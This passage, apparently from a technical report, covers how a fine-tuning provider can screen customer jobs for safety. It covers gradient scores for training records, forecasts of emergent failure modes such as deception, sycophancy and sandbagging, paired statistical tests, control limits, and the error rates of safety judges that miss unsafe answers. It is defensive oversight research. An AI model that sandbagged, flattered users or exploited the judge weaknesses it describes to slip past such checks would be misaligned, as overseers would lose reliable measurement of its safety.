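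### Scoring records by their effect

He et al.'s selection method suggests a better way to label records, using their gradients. A record's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. A record is suspect if its gradient resembles that of a harmful answer, even if its text looks harmless.

Reddy and colleagues made this fast enough for large datasets. They computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection of training data, in about an hour on eight high-end processors. At that speed, a provider can screen every example instead of a sample. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that attaches a machine-written string to a harmful request. Using a language model to judge the text and filter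 it worked less well. The removed examples included arithmetic told as stories and failed attempts to use software tools, which no content policy forbids.

*DataShield* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive score based on how far a record would shift the model's internal state in the direction associated with compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring records from Alpaca or Dolly were easier to attack than models trained on the 1,000 records that competing methods picked.

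Both scores rank records, so even a harmless dataset has a top 20%. A developer assembling training data can discard that fifth and lose little, but a provider judging a customer's dataset would need to know what score is too high.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could distinguish 6,000 insecure programming answers from 6,000 matched secure ones. They reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. This curve is different from the operating characteristic curve of an acceptance plan. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. Both models already gave harmful answers after training on the insecure code, and the researchers compared the examples with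 those answers. A provider checking a dataset before training does not have such answers yet.

### Forecasting from the whole dataset

No score for single records can be right in every case, as the backdoor experiments with mixed data showed, so it makes sense to judge the dataset as a whole. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turned this into a prediction problem. A forecaster receives a parent model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It must give the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure mode emerge, meaning that the model shows it more often by a margin larger than ordinary fine-tuning would cause. ("Choosing what to measure and setting the normal range" gives the exact rule.)

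To measure the effects of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on various selections from 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failure modes, which produced over 5,000 forecasting questions. Each test has 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each, and the model answers every question 20 times.

There are three kinds of dataset. Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, such as financial forecasts stated with false confidence or tutoring that pads an essay to suit the marking scheme. Six contain verified factual answers and should do no harm. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, Dolci and UltraChat. The researchers added faulty examples to most of these 16, making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each dataset.

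The forecaster that worked best combines four signals, all available before training:

| Signal | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs | +0.96 |
| Specific push | A score for how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Broad push | The dataset's highest such score for any failure mode | +2.40 |
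| Prior tendency | How often the parent model already picks the misaligned answer | −0.19 |

The two scores for the dataset come from language models. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 records and writes a short report on any bad patterns. ("Investigating held jobs and counting false alarms" discusses such auditing agents further.) Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some raw records and scores each failure mode from 0 to 100. Each score is an average over five readings.

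A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into one probability, combines the signals. Each signal is first expressed in standard deviations above or below its average. The formula multiplies the signals by their weights and adds the results to −1.97. If the total is *z*, the forecast is

1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

When all four signals are average, *z* is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. The forecast rises to 48% if both dataset scores are instead one standard deviation above average, and drops to 2% if both are one below. The two scores are so closely correlated (0.97) that the formula cannot separate their effects properly, so the negative weight on the specific push is not good evidence that a stronger push makes a failure less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed the specific push, the forecasts were just as good.

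### How good the forecasts are

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets they had not used for fitting. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. AUROC is the chance that a case where the failure emerged got a higher forecast than a case where it didn't.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
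|---|---|
| Four signals and logistic regression | 0.801 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Frontier models with a prompt only | 0.48–0.65 |
| The parent model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The most capable AI models are poor at making this prediction when simply asked. On a version of the test where half of the failures emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve. The four-signal forecaster reached a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, a measure that a forecaster cannot inflate by always giving the more common answer.

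The forecaster is also well calibrated, which means that about 30% of the cases it forecasts at 30% should come true, and likewise for other probabilities. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for prompted frontier models. A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, had an AUROC of 0.785, almost as good as the formula's, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

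Predicting from each failure mode's base rate alone scores 0.713, better than any prompted frontier model, because some failure modes emerge more often than others. But providers care about comparing two datasets for the same failure mode, and there the base rate's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding the parent model's prior tendency raises it to 0.70, and adding the dataset scores as well raises it to 0.80, so reading the data helps with this comparison.

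Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the parent model. Yet in their training runs, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset. Some of that is measurement noise, but it fits the earlier evidence that the same data can damage one parent model and not another.

The bigger reservation about applying these results to aggregate harm is that the faults in the datasets are in individual examples. Chen and colleagues kept a faulty example only if GPT-5 confirmed that it contained the intended fault and a safety monitor would not flag it. A reader who knew what to look for could therefore find the fault in each one. The results show that a forecaster can recognise subtle faults and predict how they will spread, but they are much weaker evidence about datasets in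 which every record is right for its setting.

### Cleaning a dataset with the forecast

A forecast can also help find the records responsible. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 good records with 250 sycophantic ones and 250 examples of sandbagging, here meaning deliberately weak programming help. A language model searching for bad records found 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecast and still only 21% with it. With a more neutral prompt and no forecast, it found 9%, so part of the gain came from wording.

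Chen and colleagues then tried the method on 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The model used the forecast to remove 244 of them. On the multiple-choice tests, the remaining data caused less misalignment than the full set in all four models tested, but the improvement was tiny, at about 1.1 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 0.3 points or less for the others. Deleting 244 random conversations worked worse than the guided deletion for two models but better for GPT-4.1, and they have no tested explanation for this.

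The benefit of cleaning the data is unclear in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model converses with the model under test for up to 30 turns and another rates how worrying the tested model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Averaged over 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. There was little misalignment to remove, so this is a weak test of the cleaning. Still, the result gives a provider little reason to delete a quarter of a customer's data based on a forecast.

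### Forecasting from the model's activations

Chen and colleagues' forecaster works with text, so outsiders can use it on models whose internals they cannot see. A provider that runs the parent model itself can also look at its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use these to make a forecast in *From Data to Behavior*. They pass each training record through the parent model before fine-tuning, take the activations at the last piece of text, and average them over the dataset. Then they ask the parent model their test questions and, while it answers, change its activations from *a* to *a* + *αh*, where *h* is the dataset's average and *α* sets the strength of the change. If the altered model starts to favour pandas, they predict that training on the data will have the same effect.

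Wang and colleagues tried it on data that teach a preference without mentioning its object. A keyword search and a GPT-4o reader both found nothing in these data. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers naming the preferred thing was as follows:

| Preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
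| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Two of the forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and the New York forecast is wrong altogether. The method also overestimated the damage from harmless instruction data. It forecast an unsafe answer rate of 52.1% after training on Alpaca examples without safety topics, but the rate rose only from 40.75% to 44.85%.

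Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for *α* and reported the best result. A provider would have to choose *α* without knowing the outcome, and the choice matters. In the Alpaca example, the forecast was 46.9% with *α* at 1, 52.1% at 2, and 1.1% at 3. Settings this strong make the model produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues also left mixtures of biased and normal data for later work, although a real customer's file is more likely to be a mixture.

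The forecast is attractive because it takes less processor time than training. On Qwen3-14B it took about 450 seconds, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 1,708 to 2,519 seconds needed for training. That saves time for a research group that would otherwise train the model just to test it. A provider will train the model anyway if the job goes ahead, so the forecast only adds processor time unless it changes what the provider does next.

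Activations have predicted behaviour more accurately in another kind of training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference tuning, in which each record pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They looked for concepts in the model's activations that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those concepts. For one model and one dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed overall, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. One of the method's correct predictions was that the model would refuse fewer unsafe requests.

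Supervised fine-tuning data have no rejected answers to compare with, so the method would need adapting. The drop from 90% to 58% is also concerning, because a provider most needs to predict behaviour tied to a particular kind of prompt. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, but in context confusion the damage appears in settings the training data do not cover.

### Whether the data can be enough

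Bakman and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue, based on their work on context confusion, that it is difficult to predict how aligned a model will be from its training data alone, so providers need to test models thoroughly after training.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Bakman and colleagues showed that approving every record does not make a dataset safe, but they did not test a forecaster that judges the dataset as a whole. Chen and colleagues did, but not on data like the advice about breeding animals, where each record is right in its setting. Their forecaster would probably fail there, because a forecast covers only the failure modes someone has listed, and none of its 16 covers discrimination or privacy. An auditor told to look for bad patterns in assistants' answers would most likely report that the advice to farmers was fine.

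Bakman and colleagues found that the internal similarity between training and test questions was already present in the parent model, and was much lower for questions from unrelated datasets. This suggests a check that could work before training. A provider could keep a library of sensitive questions, compare each customer's prompts with them, and test the subjects where similarity was high. Nobody has shown that this predicts damage reliably across many datasets, and similar questions are harmless if the customer's answers teach nothing that would be wrong elsewhere. But the check doesn't need to be very accurate if it is only used to choose test prompts.

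On present evidence, Bakman and colleagues are right about the decision that matters to a provider. Forecasts from data are better than chance for failures people have anticipated, but weak or untested for others. Chen and colleagues themselves present forecasting as a complement to testing the trained model.

### Let the forecast set the amount of testing

A provider should use the forecast to decide how much testing a job gets, and use the test results to decide whether to refuse it. Suppose that 100 of the illustrative provider's 10,000 monthly jobs are harmful, and that a forecaster is right about 69.7% of the harmful jobs and 69.7% of the harmless ones. (Balanced accuracy is an average, so the real split could differ.) If the provider refused every job forecast to be harmful, it would stop about 70 harmful jobs and 3,000 harmless ones, far more than the 99 false alarms its 1% limit allows.

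The same forecasts are useful for planning tests. The 3,070 jobs forecast to turn out badly include about 70% of the harmful ones, so a job in this group is roughly five times as likely to be harmful as a job outside it. Doubling the test length for this group alone would add 31% as many prompts as doubling it for everyone. A wrong forecast would then lead to some extra test prompts, but no customer would lose a model because of it.

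Every job would get the full standard test, and a bad forecast would add prompts about the predicted failure mode. A good forecast should never shorten the test, because forecasts are least reliable when the data look harmless and because a hostile customer could write data to get a good forecast. The provider should fix the number of prompts and the number of failures allowed before the model answers any prompts. The longer test can then have a lower miss rate than the standard test at the same 1% false alarm rate.

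A provider can still refuse a job on its data alone when the records openly break the rules.

Training and testing every job also lets the provider improve its forecasts, because each result shows whether the forecast was right. If the provider refused jobs that were forecast to turn out badly, it would never find out which of them would have been harmless. Chen and colleagues had 181 combinations of model and dataset for fitting and testing their formula. The illustrative provider would have 10,000 new results every month, from its own customers and parent models, and could refit the weights as often as it liked.

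## Choosing what to measure and setting the normal range

A safety test might show that a fine-tuned model gives bad answers to 3.5% of the prompts. The customer's data may have caused some of these, but the parent model may already have been giving some of the same bad answers, random variation in the training run may have raised the rate, and the grading software makes mistakes. A pass mark is only useful once the provider knows roughly how much each of these contributes.

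### Comparing the new model with its parent

The provider can account for the parent's share by sending both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) worked out the statistics for a similar problem at Amazon, where engineers want to know whether altering a model to make it cheaper to run has made it worse. The paper uses a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test.

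Suppose the illustrative provider tests a new model and its parent on 1,000 prompts, with these invented results:

| | New model answers acceptably | New model answers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Parent answers acceptably | 960 | 20 |
| Parent answers badly | 5 | 15 |

The parent fails on 2.0% of the prompts and the new model on 3.5%. The 975 prompts on which the two models agree don't help to show which is worse, so the test uses only the other 25. If fine-tuning had made no difference to safety, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 20 of the 25 would go against the new model is

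Σ C(25, *k*) / 2^25, summed from *k* = 20 to 25, which is about 0.2%.

Ignoring the pairing and comparing 20 failures in one thousand with 35 in another would give a probability of about 2%, which is too high to raise an alarm at a provider with a 1% false alarm rate. In Kübler and colleagues' example, where both models are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

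Pairing helps most when both models fail on the same prompts, as related models do. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave copies of the same base model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The copies' per-prompt compliance rates had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models trained from scratch on the same data in separate runs. A customer's data would probably move a model further from its parent than reordering the examples does, but the parent is still the best comparison.

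Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add nothing to the comparison. A safety team should be careful with this advice, because without those prompts the provider can no longer estimate the overall failure rate, and a change on a prompt that no harmless fine-tune has ever affected would be especially worrying.

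The provider should consider a fine-tuned model's failure rate itself as well as how it compares with the parent's, because the parent may already fail too often. Ministral-8B, for instance, complied with nearly a quarter of harmful requests before anyone fine-tuned it. The provider should also compare each new model with the original, because if a customer tunes the same model ten times, each job could raise the failure rate by one point and still look tolerable next to its immediate parent.

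### General prompts and prompts for one customer

A fixed set of general prompts lets the provider compare all jobs with one another. But it mostly misses damage confined to one subject or style of prompt, which is the kind Bakman et al. and Dubiński et al. found. The provider therefore also needs a set of prompts close to the customer's data, scored separately.

These extra prompts have no past results, so if a model fails 6% of a set written for one cattle breeder, the provider can't tell whether 6% is high. But the parent model can answer the same prompts, which gives the provider a baseline. This is probably the strongest practical reason for pairing each fine-tuned model with its parent.

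Language matters as much as subject. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. After training on the Portuguese version, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. After training in a language other than English, it generally became less compliant with harmful requests in English, so a provider that tested only in English could have recorded an improvement.

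The provider also has to choose the form of the prompts. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark without judging prose. They discarded any question on which one of three frontier models chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, because such a question was probably ambiguous. But choosing an answer from a list only approximates what a model does in conversation. Open-ended prompts are closer to real use, but they need a judge to score the responses.

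### The two-gate rule

With enough questions, a paired test will detect changes too small to matter. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a rise of half a percentage point over 200 questions can be statistically significant. They therefore count a failure mode as having emerged only if the change meets two criteria.

Gate A uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the change is real. A model's score on a question is the share of its 20 answers that are misaligned, and the difference is the fine-tuned model's score minus its parent's. The test drops differences of zero, ranks the rest by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the increases. Suppose only six questions changed, by +0.40, +0.30, +0.20, +0.15, +0.10 and −0.05. Their ranks run from 6 down to 1, and the ranks of the increases add up to 20 out of a possible 21. If fine-tuning had no effect, all 64 patterns of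 plus and minus signs would be equally likely, and only two of them give a total of 20 or more. The probability of a total that high is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%, which is below Chen and colleagues' threshold of 5%.

They chose this test over the more familiar t-test because most questions score close to 0 and the scores don't follow a bell curve. The test is one-sided because a fall in misbehaviour isn't a failure.

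Gate B tests whether the change is larger than ordinary fine-tuning would cause. To measure that, Chen and colleagues used each parent's runs on the six harmless datasets, which cover astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. For each failure mode they calculated the floor

*τ* = *μ* + *Kσ*,

where *μ* is the average change after those six runs and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The average rise has to exceed *τ*.

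They chose *K* separately for each parent model. For each candidate value, they computed the floor from three of the six harmless datasets and counted how often it wrongly flagged the other three, then repeated this for all 20 possible splits. They kept the smallest *K* with an average false positive rate of 5% or less. In a stricter check that also kept some data out of the choice of *K*, the false positive rate was 0.76%.

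A harmless job causes a false alarm only if it passes both gates by chance, so the combined rule can't raise more false alarms than the stricter gate would alone. This is why Gate A can use a 5% threshold even though the illustrative provider allows only a 1% false alarm rate per test. The provider relies mainly on Gate B to stay within that limit, so it needs to set Gate B's floor correctly.

### A floor is a control limit

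Chen and colleagues' floor has the same form as the upper limit on a Shewhart control chart, which is the average of a process in its normal state plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Shewhart charts conventionally use a multiple of 3.

Suppose six harmless fine-tunes change the parent's failure rate on the 1,000-prompt test by +0.2, +0.5, −0.1, +0.8, +0.4 and +0.6 percentage points (invented values). Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.32. With *K* at 3, the floor is

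0.4 + 3 × 0.316 = 1.35 percentage points.

The new model in the earlier example got worse by 1.5 points. That is above the floor, and McNemar's test has already shown that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the provider would hold the job.

This floor applies only to this test. If harmless fine-tuning randomly changes the verdict on 1% of prompts, chance gives the drift a standard deviation of √(0.01/*N*), where *N* is the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts that is 0.32 points, which would explain all the spread in the invented values. With 100 prompts it is 1.0 point, so a set of 100 prompts written for one customer needs a much higher floor. The provider can calculate that floor without training more models by keeping the six harmless ones and running those 100 prompts on them.

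### How far to trust six runs

Six values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If benign drift follows a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation in the example runs from 0.20 to 0.78 points. With *K* at 3, the right floor could then be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.7 points, even if the estimated mean were exactly right.

If the true standard deviation were at the top of that interval, 11% of harmless jobs would exceed the floor of 1.35, or up to 1,100 jobs a month at the illustrative volume. With *K* at 3, the false alarm rate averages about 2% over all the sets of six runs a provider might get. It would be 0.13% if the mean and standard deviation were known perfectly.

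A provider can allow for this by using a larger *K* when it has fewer runs. These values give an average false alarm rate of 1% for normally distributed drift:

| Harmless fine-tunes | *K* |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 30 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.38 |
| Unlimited | 2.33 |

With six harmless runs, the floor rises from 1.35 to 1.55 points, so the job that got worse by 1.5 points now passes. The evidence about the job hasn't changed, but the floor now includes a larger allowance for uncertainty about the normal range. A provider uncomfortable with this can reduce that uncertainty with more harmless runs.

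Chen and colleagues' labels were fairly stable. When they left out the health dataset and recalculated the floors from the other five, 8 of 426 labels changed, all from "not emerged" to "emerged". However, some of their floors were close to zero because the parent hardly changed in any of the six runs, and six such runs are poor evidence that a model never drifts. In 15% of the cases that emerged after training on potentially harmful data, the change was less than one percentage point. A provider could also set a minimum floor. Requiring a change of more than two points would have removed 14 of the 95 cases that emerged in the test set.

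### What counts as the same kind of job

The six harmless datasets resemble each other more than customers' jobs do. They are all the same size and contain factual answers, and Chen and colleagues used one set of training settings for each parent. A floor calculated from them therefore describes the normal range only for that kind of job.

Fine-tuned models can differ even when their training data is the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of each model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how a model words its answers, because repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave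 different scores. But testing each copy more thoroughly would not remove the part that comes from the seed. The harmless runs used to set the normal range should therefore use different seeds, or the range will be too narrow.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and this did far less damage than training on the original answers. If a provider had the parent model write the harmless datasets because it was cheap and convenient, the resulting floor would be so low that ordinary customers' jobs would exceed it all the time.

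The parent model and the language make an even larger difference. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful English requests that three very small models complied with changed as follows:

| Parent model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
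| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

If a provider pooled these nine changes and set *K* at 3, the floor would be about 100 percentage points, which no model could exceed. The provider clearly needs a separate floor for each parent. Llama's three changes alone give a floor of about 32 points, which is still useless, partly because it mixes English with the other two languages. These models are tiny, and Hawkins and colleagues trained them hard. The training settings matter too, since a gentler setting took Gemma to 44.1% after English data instead of 65.5%.

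The kind of task also matters. General instruction data weakened refusals in nearly every model that Cao and colleagues tried, while maths problems mostly didn't. There is less evidence on dataset size. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples in every dataset and list other sizes as untested. A floor from such runs is probably too high for a job with 50 examples and too low for one with 100,000, but someone would have to test this.

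Every split makes the runs within a group more alike but leaves fewer of them. Five parent models, nine languages and three dataset sizes make 135 groups, and six harmless runs in each would mean 810 fine-tunes. The provider could use customers' jobs instead, but some of them will be harmful, and harmful jobs in the calibration data raise the floor. The provider could reasonably start by splitting by parent model, because the differences between parent models are so large, and give a language or kind of task its own floor only when harmless runs show that it needs one.

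Grouping by task is risky. If general instruction data nearly always weaken refusals, weakened refusals are normal for that group and will pass a floor calculated from it. Quality engineers distinguish control limits, which describe how a process usually behaves, from specification limits, which define what the buyer will accept. For the illustrative provider, the 5% failure rate it wants to stop is a specification limit and should be the same for every group. A job that exceeds it is unacceptable even if its drift is normal for its group. The floor is meant to catch jobs that are unusual for their group while their failure rate still looks tolerable.

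### The judge as a measuring instrument

If the illustrative provider sends 1,000 prompts to each of 10,000 new models, it has ten million answers to grade every month, so software has to do nearly all of the grading. This software judge may be a guard model (a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text) or a general language model with written instructions. Both make mistakes, which the provider should measure.

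Two numbers describe a judge that labels answers good or bad. Let *r* be the share of bad answers that it flags, and *f* the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the judge will on average report

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 article on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in *r* and *f* as well as in *q*.

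For realistic error rates, take a judge from another field. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, so *r* is 0.871 and *f* is 0.032. A safety judge with the same error rates would report about 4.9% for a model that truly fails 2% of the time, and 7.4% for one that fails 5%. If the provider held every model with a raw score above 5% on 1,000 prompts, it would hold about four in ten of its acceptable models. The correction turns 4.9% back into

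(0.049 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 2.0%.

The weak point is *f*, because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If *f* were 0.7%, the corrected failure rate would be 4.9%, but if *f* were 9%, it would be negative, which analysts round up to zero. So the provider couldn't tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, however many prompts it used. At failure rates this low, nearly all answers are good, so *f* matters far more than *r*, and most of the human labelling should go to good answers. To estimate an *f* of about 3% to within one percentage point, the provider needs roughly 1,200 labelled good answers.

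Some safety judges are much worse than this. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which grades replies to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, passes 16.4% of hazardous answers and flags 37.9% of safe ones. With that judge, the invented provider's acceptable model would have a measured failure rate of 38.8%, and its unacceptable model 40.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate near zero is no evidence of safety if the judge misses most failures. A judge that caught only a fifth of bad answers, with no false alarms, would report a 1% failure rate for a model whose true rate is 5%.

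Small changes to the judge can also shift the measured harmful rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version of the judge's instructions. The provider should keep the judge's version and instructions constant, and recalculate every floor if it changes either.

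### When the judge reacts to fine-tuning

Pairing removes part of the judge's error. If *r* and *f* are the same for the parent and the new model, *f* cancels when the provider subtracts one score from the other, and the measured change is the true change multiplied by *r* − *f*. With the error rates above, a true rise of 1.5 points would appear as about 1.3. This modest loss also applies to the harmless runs, so the floor shrinks in proportion.

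But *r* and *f* may differ between the two models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges checked on one model's answers do worse on another's. This can badly distort a comparison. In an example from Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The correction is worth using only if someone has measured *r* and *f* on each model.

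Fiedler's two models came from different companies. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its parent, but it may write differently. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested whether that affects the judge in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and graded the answers with a guard model, Qwen3Guard. The guard flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before training and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean, so a provider should test a model in every language it will serve, including those missing from the customer's file.

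People then read Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. Three native speakers from outside the team each found that the fine-tuned model gave more unsafe answers, but they found a smaller increase than the guard had measured. For one seed, the guard measured a rise of 14.1 points, and the three readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. An author who read smaller samples found no statistically significant rise. With a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the guard measured a rise of 21 points, while two readers found a rise and two did not.

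Nikkumbh and colleagues also had the guard grade answers to harmless Korean requests, where it should have flagged almost nothing. It flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's answers than of the parent's. If that difference were entirely due to a new style of answer, the average Korean rise over the three seeds would shrink from 12.7 to 7.2 points. The check is rough, because the harmless requests had deliberately alarming wording and nobody read the answers to them. But it is easy to run, and a provider could add a few hundred such requests to its standard test. If the judge flags more answers to those as well, the provider has reason to doubt the main result.

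Calculating the floor with the same judge also gives some protection. Harmless fine-tunes change how the model writes too, so their measured drift already includes the judge's usual reaction to such changes. This works only if the harmless runs resemble the customer's job. For example, a floor measured in English would not have accounted for how the guard behaved in Korean.

Correcting every score is probably not worthwhile. Pinterest has a similar problem on a larger scale, using a language model to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same correction as an option, but in production Pinterest prefers to leave the main figure uncorrected and track the judge's error rates over time. It sends a random sample of each day's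 items to human reviewers and regularly retests the judge on expert-labelled examples. A fine-tuning provider could do the same for its paired differences, but it would still need the correction to compare a model with a fixed limit such as 5%.

Pairing also shows where human reading is most useful. In the main test by Nikkumbh's first outside reader, the guard changed its verdict between the parent and the new model on 53 of the 225 Korean prompts. Those 53 prompts accounted for 16 of the 17 additional answers that the reader marked unsafe after fine-tuning. In the invented 1,000-prompt test, the models' results differ on 25 prompts, so a person could check most of the measured change by reading 50 answers instead of 2,000.

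## How many test prompts to use and how many failures to allow

Once a judge has labelled a model's answers good or bad, the provider can apply an acceptance plan like the one for the fuses, passing the model if it gives at most *c* bad answers to *n* prompts. These two numbers determine how often the provider will hold acceptable models and pass unacceptable ones, so it makes sense to choose the error rates first and then calculate *n* and *c* from them.

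### The chance that a model passes

Suppose a model behaves badly on a share *p* of all prompts of some kind, and the provider draws *n* of those prompts at random. The number of bad answers then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance that the model passes is

P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *c*.

Each term is the chance of exactly *k* bad answers. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the sum against *p*. It starts at 100% for a model that never fails, stays high for a while, then falls towards zero as the failure rate rises. A larger sample makes the fall steeper, so the plan separates good models from bad ones more sharply.

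*Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Klauenberg, Müller and Elster, 2021) gives the example of a plan that tests *n* = 86 instruments and allows *c* = 2 faulty ones. European law on measuring instruments, such as water meters and taximeters, calls for batches with 1% faulty instruments to pass 95% of the time and batches with 7% to pass only 5% of the time. By the formula, the plan accepts 94.4% of batches at 1% and 5.5% at 7%, so it just misses both targets. The smallest plan that meets both targets has *n* = 109 and *c* = 3.

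An official guide interpreted the same law differently, making 95% the maximum probability that a batch with 1% faulty instruments passes. The manufacturer needs 95% to be the minimum. Klauenberg and colleagues point out that, under the guide's interpretation, a valid plan could reject as many as 35% of good batches. A provider should therefore write down both of its error rates as upper limits.

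### The invented provider's plan

The illustrative provider accepts a 2% failure rate, wants to stop 5%, and allows 1% false alarms and 5% misses. Its plan has to satisfy two conditions:

- P(accept) is at least 99% when *p* = 2%.
- P(accept) is at most 5% when *p* = 5%.

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the American standards agency NIST, explains that no simple formula gives *n* and *c* directly. A computer can find them quickly, though. The search that Klie and colleagues describe starts with *c* = 0. For each *c*, the miss rate sets a minimum number of prompts and the false alarm rate sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no plan with that *c* works, so the search tries the next one. With 18 failures allowed, the provider would need at least 530 prompts to limit misses but at most 521 to limit false alarms. With 19 allowed, any number of prompts from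 554 to 558 works.

The smallest plan is therefore *n* = 554 and *c* = 19. It holds 0.93% of models that fail at exactly 2% and passes 4.9% of those that fail at exactly 5%. Rounding up to 560 prompts changes these rates to 1.03% and 4.4%. The first is slightly over the 1% limit, which means about three extra false alarms a month if all 10,000 models fail at 2%. Most providers would accept this for a round number, and the examples below use 560.

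Here is the chance of passing under this plan, the measuring-instrument plan, and a plan with only 100 prompts:

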